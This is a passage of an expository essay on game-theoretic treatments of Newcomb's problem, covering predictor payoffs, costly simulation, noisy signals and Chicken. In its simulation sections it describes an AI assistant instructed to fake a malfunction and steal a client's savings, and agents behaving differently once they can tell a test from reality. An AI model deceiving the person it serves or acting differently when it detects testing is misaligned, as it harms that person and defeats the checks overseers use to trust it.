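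Repeating the game can also lead to one-boxing. According to Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, the agent should take both boxes in a single round and one box if the game repeats indefinitely, and Nozick's description is ambiguous between the two. The predictor then needs no special powers, because two players facing the same symmetric game will behave alike. But it does need the payoffs of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, including a gain from leaving the box empty whatever the agent does, and Nozick's story includes no such gain.

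Wolpert and Benford prove that the one-boxer's game and the two-boxer's game are incompatible by deriving a contradiction like the one in the arithmetic above. Suppose the predictor guarantees to be right 90% of the time about each choice, while the agent two-boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast is. Because the choice is independent of the forecast, one-boxers and two-boxers must be equally likely to face a forecast of two-boxing. But the guarantee makes that probability 90% for two-boxers and 10% for one-boxers, so both conditions can't hold. The only exception is an agent who is certain to choose one way, and Wolpert and Benford note that such an agent does better if that choice is one-boxing.

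Wolpert and Benford also conclude that both players' payoffs are irrelevant. The contradiction does arise before payoffs are considered, but payoffs still determine whether the predictor would choose to be accurate. In the one-boxer's game, Wolpert and Benford treat the predictor's accuracy as fixed. They mention that some writers instead treat the predictor as an antagonist whose payoff is the negative of the agent's. Such a predictor would never fill the box in either game.

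### Weber's model: a chance to revise the box

Weber combines the blind game and the informed game in one model, with a single number for the agent's uncertainty between them. The transparent box holds r and the opaque box holds either R or nothing. The game has three stages:

1. The predictor puts R or nothing in the opaque box and announces the usual rule.
2. The agent chooses without seeing what is inside.
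3. With probability p, the predictor sees what the agent did and can change the contents. Otherwise they stay as they were.

The predictor gets 0 if the final contents fit the rule and −1 if they do not. The probability p is the agent's belief, and both players know it.

Weber solves the game backwards. At the last stage, a predictor that can revise the box will make the contents fit the choice. Let x be the sum it put in at the start. The agent's expected payoffs are:

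- One-boxing: pR + (1 − p)x
- Two-boxing: r + (1 − p)x

The term with x is the same in both, so the original contents do not matter. One-boxing is at least as good when p ≥ r/R, which is 0.001 with the standard prizes. The predictor can work this out too, so it fills the box at the start if p is above the threshold and leaves it empty if p is below. It is right in both cases and never has to revise anything. An agent who thinks the predictor has a one-in-500 chance of being able to intervene leaves with $1 million, and one who puts the chance at one in 2,000 leaves with $1,000.

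This threshold is equivalent to the familiar requirement that the two conditional accuracies add up to more than 1.001. Whatever the predictor does at the start, the probability that the box is full is exactly p higher for a one-boxer than for a two-boxer. The two accuracies therefore add up to 1 + p, which exceeds 1.001 only if p > 0.001.

The box's original contents don't matter to an agent who values money in proportion to its amount, as assumed so far, but they do matter to other agents. A cautious agent whose utility is the square root of the money takes one box only if p is above a threshold, which is about 0.032 if the agent expects the box to start empty and 0.0005 if the agent expects it to start full. At p = 0.01, an agent who expects an empty box therefore takes both, and one who expects a full box takes one. Each expectation is self-fulfilling, and the predictor is right in both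 cases. There are thus two equilibria when p is between the thresholds, although Weber calls the equilibrium unique for cautious agents, and wanting to be right gives the predictor no reason to prefer either.

For a risk-seeking agent, the order of the thresholds is reversed. If utility is the square of the money, the threshold is one in a million for a box that starts empty and about 0.002 for a box that starts full. At p = 0.001, this agent one-boxes if the box starts empty, gambling that the predictor will fill it later, and two-boxes if it starts full, gambling that the predictor will leave it full. Either way, the predictor's initial choice is wrong unless it gets the chance to revise it.

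The predictor could still achieve a perfect record by planning never to put money in the box, even after seeing someone one-box. One-boxing would then bring nothing and two-boxing $1,000, so the agent would take both boxes and the predictor would be right. Weber's proposition for this case gives the same result, although a line in its proof mistakenly has the agent taking one box. But the plan rests on a threat that is not credible, because if someone did one-box and the predictor had a chance to revise, it would rather fill the box than be wrong.

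Weber also considers a predictor that knows nothing about the individual agent. Suppose agents value money in proportion to its amount and their beliefs about p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only one in a thousand then falls below the threshold, so a predictor that fills the box for everyone is right 99.9% of the time. Weber observes that this fits the usual description of the predictor as highly reliable.

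The match is less impressive than it looks, because the predictor is a base-rate forecaster that is correct about every one-boxer and almost no two-boxers. Its accuracy reaches 99.9% because an assumption about beliefs makes nearly everyone one-box. The same policy would have been correct for 71% of Gardner's readers who chose one box or both, and for less than half of philosophers.

If the predictor can also make the agent worse off, it can persuade even sceptics to one-box without knowing their individual beliefs. If everyone thinks there is at least a one-in-10,000 chance that it can change what is in the box, a $9 million penalty for two-boxing is enough on Weber's formula. As the penalty, he imagines a box that is likely to explode. He grants that the threat must be credible. A predictor that only wants the contents to match the choice has no reason to carry out the threat, because an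 empty box would match two-boxing just as well.

### Why a causal theorist can accept Weber's answer

The main objection to this as a resolution of Newcomb's problem is that p is a chance of causal influence. If the predictor may look at the choice and then change the box's contents, one-boxing raises the chance of $1 million by p and costs $1,000, so someone who follows CDT will also one-box whenever p is above 0.001. The theories disagree about the case in which the agent is sure that the choice cannot affect the contents. In that case p is zero, and under Weber's model the agent should two-box however good the predictor's record is.

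Making the prediction later does not by itself create the influence that the model needs. Lewis pointed out that the prediction may come before, during or after the choice, as long as the agent can have no effect on it. The post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives an example in which the agent chooses first, and the predictor then runs its forecasting program without looking at the choice and fills the box. CDT still recommends taking two boxes, because the program's output does not depend causally on the act. Weber's third stage makes a difference to CDT because the predictor observes the agent, so the agent causally affects the observation.

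Weber's threshold is still useful to someone facing an actual predictor. A trick might explain a long run of successes, and a convinced two-boxer who thinks there is a one in 500 chance of that should take one box. Guarding the box would remove this reason for taking one box, but it would not settle the original disagreement.

### An equilibrium for players who expect to be foreseen

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) keeps the order of moves but changes the definition of equilibrium. Each player assumes that everyone foresees the actual outcome, and that if they had acted differently, earlier players would have foreseen that too and responded to it. Players therefore don't treat everyone else's strategy as fixed when they consider acting differently.

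Their simplest example has two players, Peter and Mary. Peter can walk away, which gives both 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can honor that trust, which gives each 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. On the standard analysis, Mary would cheat, so Peter walks away and both get 0.

Fourny and his co-authors apply two principles:

- Discard any outcome that a player, foreseeing it, would avoid by making a different move that guarantees something better.
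- When everything left in one branch is better for the player than everything left in the others, the player takes that branch.

Peter would walk away if he foresaw Mary cheating, so the first principle rules out cheating as the outcome that everyone foresees. He can then get 0 by walking away or 1 by trusting Mary, so he trusts her and she doesn't cheat. Fourny and colleagues prove that every finite game of this kind, in which players see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between outcomes, has exactly one such equilibrium, and that no other outcome is better for both players.

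In Newcomb's problem the agent does not see the predictor's move, so the relevant method is the one in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017), which works on a payoff table. It strikes out every cell in which some player gets less than they could have guaranteed, then repeats this on the remaining cells. Like the earlier method, it does not allow ties. A predictor that only wants to be right is indifferent between the two cells where its prediction is correct, so it needs some further preference before the method applies.

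Suppose the predictor slightly prefers being right with a full box to being right with an empty one. It assigns 3 to one-boxing with a full box, 2 to two-boxing with an empty box, 1 to one-boxing with an empty box, and 0 to two-boxing with a full box. The agent can guarantee $1,000 by two-boxing, which rules out one-boxing with an empty box. The predictor can guarantee itself at least 1 by leaving the box empty, which rules out two-boxing with a full box. In the two remaining outcomes, the prediction is correct. One-boxing now guarantees the agent $1 million and filling the box guarantees the predictor 3, which rules out two-boxing with an empty box, so the agent one-boxes and gets the million.

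If the predictor slightly prefers to be right with an empty box, its payoffs of 3 and 2 swap. The first round is the same, but in the second the agent's guarantee of a million rules out the empty box and the predictor's guarantee of 3 rules out the full one, so no outcome survives. Fourny proves that a game never has more than one such equilibrium, but some games, including this one, have none. Even players who assume perfect prediction therefore cannot settle Newcomb's problem until they know something about the predictor's preferences beyond its wish to be right.

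A two-boxer can also reject the starting assumption. Once Peter has trusted her, Mary can get 2 instead of 1 by cheating, and the theory rules this out only because Peter would have foreseen it. Fourny replies that a lack of causal influence does not imply that the past would have been the same had the agent chosen differently, and compares the decision and the forecast to measurements on a pair of entangled particles. The comparison shows that the assumption is coherent, but not that a given predictor would have been right about the choice the agent did not make. That depends on the predictor's conditional accuracy, and so on how it works. Fourny and colleagues regard one-boxers and two-boxers as equally rational but making different assumptions on this point.

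### Can every rule be written as a payoff?

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* considers predictors that respond to what an agent would do in situations that may never arise. It argues that any such predictor can be rewritten as a player that maximises some utility and behaves in the same way. For these predictors at least, the post denies that there is a deep difference between following a rule and having payoffs.

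Any rule for filling the box makes sense for a predictor that gets a payoff of 1 for following it and 0 for breaking it. This holds equally for a rule that rewards two-boxers or one that fills the box only on certain days. Such a payoff doesn't explain the rule, because it only restates it. A useful payoff would also let us predict other behavior, such as what the predictor would do if the prizes changed or if it had to provide the money itself.

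The claim can fail if there are limits on what the predictor's payoff may depend on. An example is Nozick's condition that the predictor leave the box empty for an agent who randomises. Suppose the predictor cares only about the agent's final choice and the box's contents, and strictly prefers to fill the box for an agent who is certain to one-box. An agent who will two-box with a probability of one in a million is almost the same prospect, so the predictor will want to fill the box for that agent too, which breaks the condition. Weber's predictor obeys it only because its payoff depends on the agent's strategy, including any randomising, not just on the resulting act.

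In an online discussion, Nicolas Macé described predictors as followers who observe the agent's choice and give their best response. When another participant asked whether a suitable utility function must always exist, Macé conceded that a predictor's behaviour might not maximise utility under any beliefs. For instance, the predictor might have overlooked an important possibility or might settle for an action that is good enough. He thought game theory could still be useful for analysing such predictors, as long as it makes sense to think of them as agents.

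### Who pays for the million

The standard rule is easier to assess if we include money in the predictor's payoff. Let A be the dollar value the predictor places on the contents matching the choice, and let C be its cost of filling the box. If it enjoys giving the money away, C is negative. Suppose it foresees the choice perfectly.

With a one-boxer, the predictor gets A − C from filling the box and 0 from leaving it empty, so it fills the box if A is greater than C. With a two-boxer, it gets −C from filling the box and A from leaving it empty, so it leaves the box empty if A is greater than −C. Both halves of the rule are strict best responses only when A is greater than |C|, which means the predictor must care more about being right than about the money.

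| Predictor | Value of being right (A) | Cost of filling (C) | For a one-boxer | For a two-boxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends someone else's money | $10 | $0 | Fills | Leaves empty |
| Pays from its own pocket | $10 | $1,000,000 | Leaves empty | Leaves empty |
| Pays, but prizes its record | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Fills | Leaves empty |
| Generous | $10 | −$1,000 | Fills | Fills |
| Indifferent | $0 | $0 | Either | Either |

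A predictor that spends someone else's money needs only a slight preference for being right, but one that spends its own must value each correct result at more than a million dollars. It must also care about what is in the box, not just whether its forecast is right. Otherwise it could write the forecast on a slip of paper and be right about one-boxers without paying them.

Nozick suggested that the agent might know the predictor to be friendly. A predictor that cared more about the agent's wealth than about its own record would also break the rule, because it would fill the opaque box for everyone, including two-boxers. An indifferent predictor would lose nothing by following the rule or by doing the opposite, so the agent would have to rely on the predictor's habits to judge which it would do.

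A generous predictor would fill the box for everyone, and one that paid from its own pocket and cared little about its record would leave it empty for everyone. An agent who knew it faced one of these predictors would not need to choose between decision theories, because EDT and CDT would both recommend taking both boxes. Their recommendations differ only when the box's contents correlate with the agent's choice, and a predictor with payoffs of its own has a positive reason to arrange that correlation only if A exceeds the size of C.

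A predictor might instead want people to one-box, perhaps because it approves of those who do. It then has a reason to be known for paying one-boxers, so it may fill the box for the current agent if it expects many more agents to hear what it did. If no later agents will hear, wanting people to one-box gives it no reason to pay, because the contents of the box cannot affect the current agent's choice.

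## When predicting is worth the cost

The predictors described so far either foresaw the choice for free or had a fixed chance of seeing it. An actual predictor would have to scan brains, run programs or interview people, and it might decide that the results weren't worth the expense. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) made that decision part of the game in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. In their model, one player can pay a fixed fee to learn exactly what the other will do and then choose the best response. They had AI agents in mind, whose source code another party might be able to run, but the mathematics applies to any predictor with a reliable but costly method.

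### A trust game with a fee

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice expects this, so without simulation she walks away in every Nash equilibrium.

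Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a test environment and see whether it would cooperate. The assistant either can't tell that it is in a test or can't act on that knowledge. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
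| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates, then trusts only a cooperator** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Alice can't simulate every time in equilibrium. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, so she would do better to save the fee and trust blindly. But if she always trusted blindly, Bobble would defect. In an equilibrium with simulation, both players must therefore randomise, and players randomise only between options that are equally good for them.

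Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice's expected payoffs are:

- Trusting blindly: 25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d
- Simulating: 25(1 − d) − 7 = 18 − 25d

These are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble defects 7% of the time. Let t be the probability that Alice trusts blindly, and suppose she simulates otherwise. Bobble gets 25 from cooperating in either case. Defecting pays 150 only when Alice trusts blindly, so it is worth 150t on average. The two are equal when t = 1/6, so Alice trusts blindly one time in six. On average she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas both get nothing if she walks away.

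Alice is the predictor here. If we count blind trust as a forecast of cooperation, she is right about every cooperator and five out of six defectors, or 98.8% of the time overall. Forecasting cooperation every time would be right 93% of the time. The simulations she pays for add less than six percentage points to her overall accuracy, but they raise her accuracy about defectors from zero to 83%. Her accuracy about defectors deters Bobble from defecting, and without it the 93% cooperation rate would collapse.

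### What the information is worth

The value of information is how much more the predictor can expect to get by learning the other player's action before choosing than by making its best uninformed choice. If the probability that Bobble defects, d, is below 20%, Alice's best uninformed choice is to trust. Simulating then saves her $100,000 whenever Bobble would have defected, so it is worth $100,000 × d. Above 20%, her best uninformed choice is to walk away, and simulating gains her $25,000 whenever Bobble would have cooperated. The value peaks at $20,000, when d is 20%, so Alice would never pay more than that to simulate.

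Kovařík and colleagues prove that when a predictor simulates only some of the time, the value of the information must equal the fee. The predictor would always simulate if the information were worth more than the fee, and would never simulate if it were worth less.

Alice doesn't simulate more often when simulation gets cheaper. If the fee falls from $7,000 to $1,000, she still simulates five times in six, while Bobble's defection rate falls from 7% to 1%. Her simulation rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between payoffs of 25 and 150t, neither of which depends on the fee. Alice's average gain rises to $23,750, and Bobble's stays at $25,000. In general, as the fee changes, the predictor's strategy in a given equilibrium stays constant and the other player's changes linearly, except at a finite number of fees.

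A low fee doesn't guarantee that the players will cooperate. At $7,000, if Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, simulating is not worth the money and she walks away. Bobble then gains nothing by becoming more honest, because Alice never finds out. If Bobble is certain to defect, Alice learns nothing by simulating, so this equilibrium survives even when simulation is free. It disappears only if someone pays Alice to simulate, because then she always simulates and Bobble becomes the leader.

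The example is one case of a general theorem. Kovařík and colleagues call a game a generalised trust game if letting the agent commit to an action, in full view of the predictor, would leave both players better off than any Nash equilibrium of the original game. They prove that if the fee is positive but low enough, such a game has an equilibrium with some simulation that is strictly better for both players than every equilibrium without simulation. The theorem excludes games in which the predictor's way of breaking ties affects the agent's payoff. In this equilibrium, the agent mostly takes the action it would have committed to, and deviates with a probability proportional to the fee. In some games outside this class, simulation harms one or both players.

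### Newcomb's problem with a fee

The theorem applies to the earlier Newcomb predictor that gets 2 for correctly predicting one-boxing, 1 for correctly predicting two-boxing and 0 for a mistake, because both players gain if the predictor learns the agent's choice. Suppose that simulating the agent lowers the predictor's payoff by 0.01, and let d now be the probability that the agent two-boxes.

Filling the box without looking gives the predictor 2(1 − d), and simulating gives it 2(1 − d) + d − 0.01, so the two are equal when d = 0.01. The agent gets $1 million by one-boxing. If the predictor fills the box without looking with probability t, the agent's expected payoff from two-boxing is $1,000,000t + $1,000, which equals $1 million when t = 0.999.

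The predictor simulates one agent in a thousand and fills the box for everyone else. It is right about every one-boxer and 0.1% of two-boxers, and since 99% of agents one-box, its overall accuracy is 99%. Its two conditional accuracies add up to 1.001, exactly the point at which one-boxing breaks even with two-boxing. When gathering information takes resources, a predictor gathers only enough to keep most agents one-boxing, and its record is almost the same as that of a forecaster who always predicts one-boxing.

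A predictor that gets 1 for any correct forecast could play the same way, but would get only 0.99. In the equilibrium where everyone takes both boxes, it gets 1 without simulating anyone. When the predictor can rely on everyone two-boxing, simulation is therefore worthwhile only if it wants people to one-box as well as wanting to be right.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment Derek Parfit published in 1984, a traveller stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a ride to town. Once they arrive, the traveller has no selfish reason to pay, so a driver who foresees this will leave the traveller in the desert. Kovařík and colleagues observe that this is a variant of their trust game. In the usual story, the driver always predicts what the traveller will do and always responds to the prediction in the same way. If we give the driver payoffs, we can ask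 when predicting is worthwhile.

Suppose the ride costs the driver $100 and the promised reward is $300. The driver gains $200 from a traveller who pays and loses $100 on one who doesn't. Finding out whether a traveller will pay, for example by questioning them, costs $10. If a share d of travellers won't pay, checking saves the driver an average of $100d per traveller. This saving equals the $10 cost of checking when d = 0.1, so one traveller in ten cheats and the driver makes $170 on average.

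How often the driver looks depends on V, the dollar value the traveller places on being rescued. A traveller who will pay is always rescued and gets V − 300. One who won't pay gets V if the driver doesn't look, and otherwise isn't rescued. Their average payoffs are equal when the driver looks with probability 300/V, which is 30% if rescue is worth $1,000 to the traveller and 0.03% if it is worth $1 million. Travellers who value rescue more cheat just as often as those who value it less, because drivers check them less often.

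In this model, the traveller has already decided whether to pay when the driver looks, and does not reconsider. A real traveller might change their mind in town, so the $10 is well spent only if the driver's method can both detect present intentions and predict later changes.

### Paying to find honest people

The economist Robert Frank asked a similar question about whole populations. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he argued that being known to blush when lying can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. In his model, as described in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021), people pair up for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Some are honest and always cooperate, while others always cheat. Outward signs of emotion, such as posture or facial expression, help people tell the two types apart,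 but honest people have to give up some of their payoff to recognise one another.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an honest person can give up 0.5 to be sure of finding an honest partner, for a net payoff of 1.5. With a random partner, they can expect 2h, where h is the share of honest people, so checking is worthwhile only if h is below 75%.

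Below that share, honest people check and cheats have to deal with one another, so the number of honest people grows. Above it, nobody bothers to check, so the number of cheats grows. The population settles at 75% honest, or at 90% if checking costs only 0.2. This agrees with Frank's general claim in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* that a society will have more defectors the more it costs to detect character. Checking would not be worthwhile if everyone were honest, so some cheats survive, and Bobble sometimes defects for the same reason.

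The main objection to Frank's model is that it ignores mimicry. Koliofotis explains that the model includes honest people with the sign and dishonest people without it, but leaves out dishonest people with the sign. If such mimics could arise, they would take over and drive out honesty. Koliofotis replies that an emotion may cause both the honest behaviour and the visible sign, so a person could not lose one without losing the other. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, a sign produced by the reasoning that leads to one-boxing would be much harder to fake than a mere proxy.

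Critics also question whether the prisoner's dilemma is the right game. *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) argues that emotions can commit people in assurance games, where each player wants to cooperate if the other does, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, defend Frank's idea but recommend studying it in games with a sequence of moves, such as the trust game. In those games, a commitment to act unselfishly can benefit the person who makes it by changing how others treat them, provided others can tell who is committed.

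### When the agent can randomise

The 2023 model assumes that simulation reveals the agent's exact action, even if the agent chooses by tossing a coin. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a predictor that learns only the probability of each action. In its version of the trust game, cooperation gives each side $20,000, a defecting robot takes $100,000 from Alice, and simulation costs $2,000.

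A robot that always cooperates is no longer Bob's best choice. If it cooperates 99% of the time, Alice will still trust it after simulating, and Bob gains from the occasional theft. He can keep lowering the rate until Alice is indifferent between trusting the robot and walking away, which happens at 100/120, or about 83%. Alice has already paid the fee by then, so it doesn't limit how far he can go. But at that rate she expects no profit from trusting the robot, so she has no reason to pay the fee. The only equilibrium outcome is that she walks away, as she would if simulation were impossible.

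The Newcomb predictor with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 has the same difficulty. If it can learn only the probability that the agent will one-box, it fills the box whenever that probability is at least a third. The agent's best plan is then to one-box exactly a third of the time, which gets the million every time and usually the extra $1,000. Against this agent the predictor does just as well by leaving the box empty without looking, so it has no incentive to simulate the agent. Nozick's condition that the predictor leaves the box empty for agents who randomise would remove the problem, but a predictor with these payoffs would rather fill the box for anyone who one-boxes more than a third of the time.

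Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose she can register her business somewhere safer, which reduces each side's profit to $10,000 and her possible loss to $25,000. Bob must now keep the robot's cooperation rate above about 88%, because below that Alice would switch from full to partial trust, which is worse for him. At 88% Alice makes a profit, so simulation can be worth the fee. In equilibrium, Bob mostly submits the 88% robot but sometimes one that always defects, while Alice either simulates or trusts partially without simulating. With a $2,000 fee, Bob submits the defecting robot 8% of the time, because at that rate simulating saves Alice an average of 8% of $25,000, which equals the fee.

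All these models also assume that the agent can't tell a simulation from the real situation. An agent that could tell them apart would one-box in the simulation and two-box in reality. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a case where cooperation depends on this assumption. Before playing a prisoner's dilemma, two agents watch a simulation of themselves playing it. If the simulated agents see no simulation of their own, any agent that sees one knows it is real, and both betray. If the simulated agents also watch simulations, and so on, with a small chance at each level that the process stops, no agent can be sure that it is real. The situation is then equivalent to an indefinitely repeated game, in which cooperation can be an equilibrium.

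In games that really are repeated, a predictor can also save money by checking less as trust builds. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models trust as a decision to stop monitoring a partner every round, and mentions simulating an AI agent's source code as one monitoring expense that trust could reduce. Trust-based strategies evolve in a wide range of repeated social dilemmas and make cooperation more common.

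### Why a follower might ignore a good signal

A predictor's information may also be unreliable. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a little noise in the signal eliminates the leader's advantage from moving first.

The argument is easy to follow in a game that Huck and Müller (1998) based on Bagwell's example in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. The leader chooses S or C. The follower sees a signal of that choice and then also chooses S or C. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

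| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader chooses C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

This is a Newcomb problem with different payoffs. Choosing C gives the leader an extra 1.60 whatever the follower does, just as two-boxing gives the agent an extra $1,000. The leader gets 3.20 more if the follower chooses S, which corresponds to filling the box. The follower always does better by matching the leader.

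If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader chooses S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 4.80 instead of 3.20. If the signal is wrong 1% of the time, a follower who is certain that the leader has chosen S will treat a signal of C as an error and still choose S. The leader can therefore switch to C without changing the follower's choice and get 6.40, so choosing S for certain is not an equilibrium. Choosing C for certain is an equilibrium, because the follower then dismisses any signal of S and the leader gains nothing by switching to S. The argument holds for any nonzero error rate, however small.

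van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. If the leader occasionally chooses C, a signal of C might be true, and the follower has a reason to respond to it. They showed that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium of this kind, which comes close to the outcome with perfect observation as the noise shrinks. They also proposed a theory of how players select among equilibria, and it picks this one.

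### Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate signal

The calculation below, which is not from any of these papers, applies this argument to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor examines the agent and gets a signal, "one box" or "two boxes", that is correct 90% of the time whichever way the agent chooses. The predictor's payoff is 1 if the contents of the box match the choice and 0 otherwise, and nothing is deducted for getting the signal. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes.

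The predictor fills the box when the signal leaves one-boxing more likely than two-boxing:

- After "one box", this requires 0.9p > 0.1(1 − p), or p > 0.1.
- After "two boxes", this requires 0.1p > 0.9(1 − p), or p > 0.9.

At exactly 0.1 or 0.9, the predictor is indifferent after the corresponding signal and may randomise.

Let f₁ be the probability that the predictor fills the box after predicting "one box", and f₂ the probability that it fills the box after predicting "two boxes". A one-boxer finds the million with probability 0.9f₁ + 0.1f₂, and a two-boxer with probability 0.1f₁ + 0.9f₂. The difference is 0.8(f₁ − f₂). One-boxing costs the agent $1,000, so the agent is indifferent when 800,000(f₁ − f₂) = 1,000, or f₁ − f₂ = 0.00125.

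We can now check each value of p:

- If p is below 0.1, the predictor never fills the box, so the agent strictly prefers two-boxing. The only equilibrium in this range is p = 0.
- If p = 0.1, the predictor leaves the box empty after "two boxes" and is indifferent after "one box". The agent is willing to randomise if f₁ = 0.00125.
- If p is between 0.1 and 0.9, the predictor follows its signal exactly. The agent then strictly prefers one-boxing and won't randomise, so there is no equilibrium.
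- If p = 0.9, the predictor fills the box after "one box" and is indifferent after "two boxes". The agent is willing to randomise if f₂ = 1 − 0.00125 = 0.99875.
- If p is above 0.9, the predictor always fills the box, so the agent strictly prefers two-boxing and there is no equilibrium.

| Probability of one-boxing | Fills after "one box" | Fills after "two boxes" | Agent expects | Predictor is right |
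|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $1,000 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0 | $1,125 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.99875 | $999,875 | 90% |

In the third equilibrium, the predictor acts on only one in 800 "two boxes" signals, which is enough to keep the agent willing to one-box. The agent does better than it would with a predictor that always follows its signal. Everyone would one-box with such a predictor, but an error would leave the box empty for one in ten, so winnings would average $900,000.

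It would be hard to tell from the predictor's record that it had a good signal. In the third equilibrium it is right about 99.99% of one-boxers and 0.11% of two-boxers, and it would also be right 90% of the time if it filled the box for everyone. Its conditional accuracies add up to 1.001, as in the game with a fee. They do so in any equilibrium where the agent randomises, because the agent must be indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing. Most versions of the problem assume high accuracy about both kinds of player, so their predictor must either follow its signal even when that is not a best response or make almost no errors.

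A predictor that only wants to be right prefers the first equilibrium, where it never makes a mistake and the agent gets $1,000. Its preference changes if correctly predicting one-boxing is worth 2 to it. The predictor then fills the box more readily after "two boxes", and its point of indifference moves from p = 0.9 to p = 9/11, or about 82%. The agent still expects $999,875, and the predictor expects about 1.64, compared with 1 when everyone two-boxes.

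### Which equilibrium to expect

Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students in Berlin, with 20 pairs at each noise level and new partners in each of five rounds. With 1% noise, the number of leaders choosing S rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. By Bagwell's argument, leaders should abandon S, so the results favour van Damme and Hurkens.

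With 10% noise, followers in that equilibrium would respond to a signal of C by choosing C 62.5% of the time, but the actual followers did so in 41 of 48 cases, or 85%. Leaders may therefore have kept their advantage partly because followers trusted the signal too much. A follower in the Newcomb equilibrium would have to trust the signal far less, disregarding 799 of every 800 warnings, and the experiment doesn't show that people would do that.

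Theoretical work since then has not settled the matter. Schlag (2001) examined Bagwell's game under many models of learning and evolution and found that almost all allow the equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, had shown that, outside special cases, when the noise is small, at least one of the outcomes that credible play allows without noise is still approximately an equilibrium outcome. Their result leaves open whether players would reach that outcome.

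A cost of observing can have the same effect as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard market games, if the follower has to pay even a small amount to see the leader's move, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the move were invisible. This is consistent with the theorem about trust games, which covers games with a finite number of actions, because firms in these market games typically choose from a continuous range of prices or quantities. But when the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy, Pelosse (2024) finds, in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, an equilibrium with randomised choices that fully preserves the value of commitment.

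*Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) points out that Bagwell's argument also needs every signal to be possible whatever the leader does. If the noise has limits, some signals rule out some actions, and the follower can't dismiss them as errors. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor finds conclusive proof of two-boxing in a small share z of two-boxers, never finds it in a one-boxer, and otherwise learns nothing. If it fills the box unless it finds proof, an agent who two-boxes gains $1,000 but loses the million with probability z, so one-boxing for certain is an equilibrium whenever z is at least 0.001. Everyone one-boxing can therefore be an equilibrium when the predictor learns nothing about 99.8% of two-boxers, but not when its signal is right 99.8% of the time about everybody.

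## When foresight harms the predictor

In a trust game, both players benefit when the predictor can easily simulate the agent, because the agent gains from being trusted and the predictor gains from knowing whom to trust. In some games without this shared interest, a predictor whose forecasts are effortless and always right can do worse than an ordinary player.

### Playing chicken with a predictor

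In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or drive straight. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the agent's rank first.

| | Predictor swerves | Predictor drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Agent drives straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Chicken has two Nash equilibria in which neither driver randomises. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Both drivers want to be the one who goes straight, but an ordinary driver has no way to guarantee it.

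Now suppose the predictor foresees the agent's choice and plays its best response, and the agent knows this. If the agent swerves, the predictor drives straight and the agent gets 2. If the agent drives straight, the predictor swerves to avoid a crash and the agent gets 4. The agent therefore drives straight, and the predictor gets 2. Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), imagines the predictor as a godlike "superior being" and calls this result the paradox of omniscience.

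The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) studies an agent who knows that forecasts are right with probability p and expects the predictor to act on them. If we treat the table's ranks as utilities, driving straight is worth 4p + (1 − p) to this agent and swerving is worth 2p + 3(1 − p), so driving straight is better whenever p is above one half.

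A worse crash raises that threshold. If crashing is worth −97 instead of 1, the agent drives straight only when p is above 98%. Against a predictor that is right 95% of the time, the agent swerves, and the predictor averages 3.95. If the predictor became perfect and the agent knew, the agent would drive straight and the predictor would get 2.

### Which games have this feature

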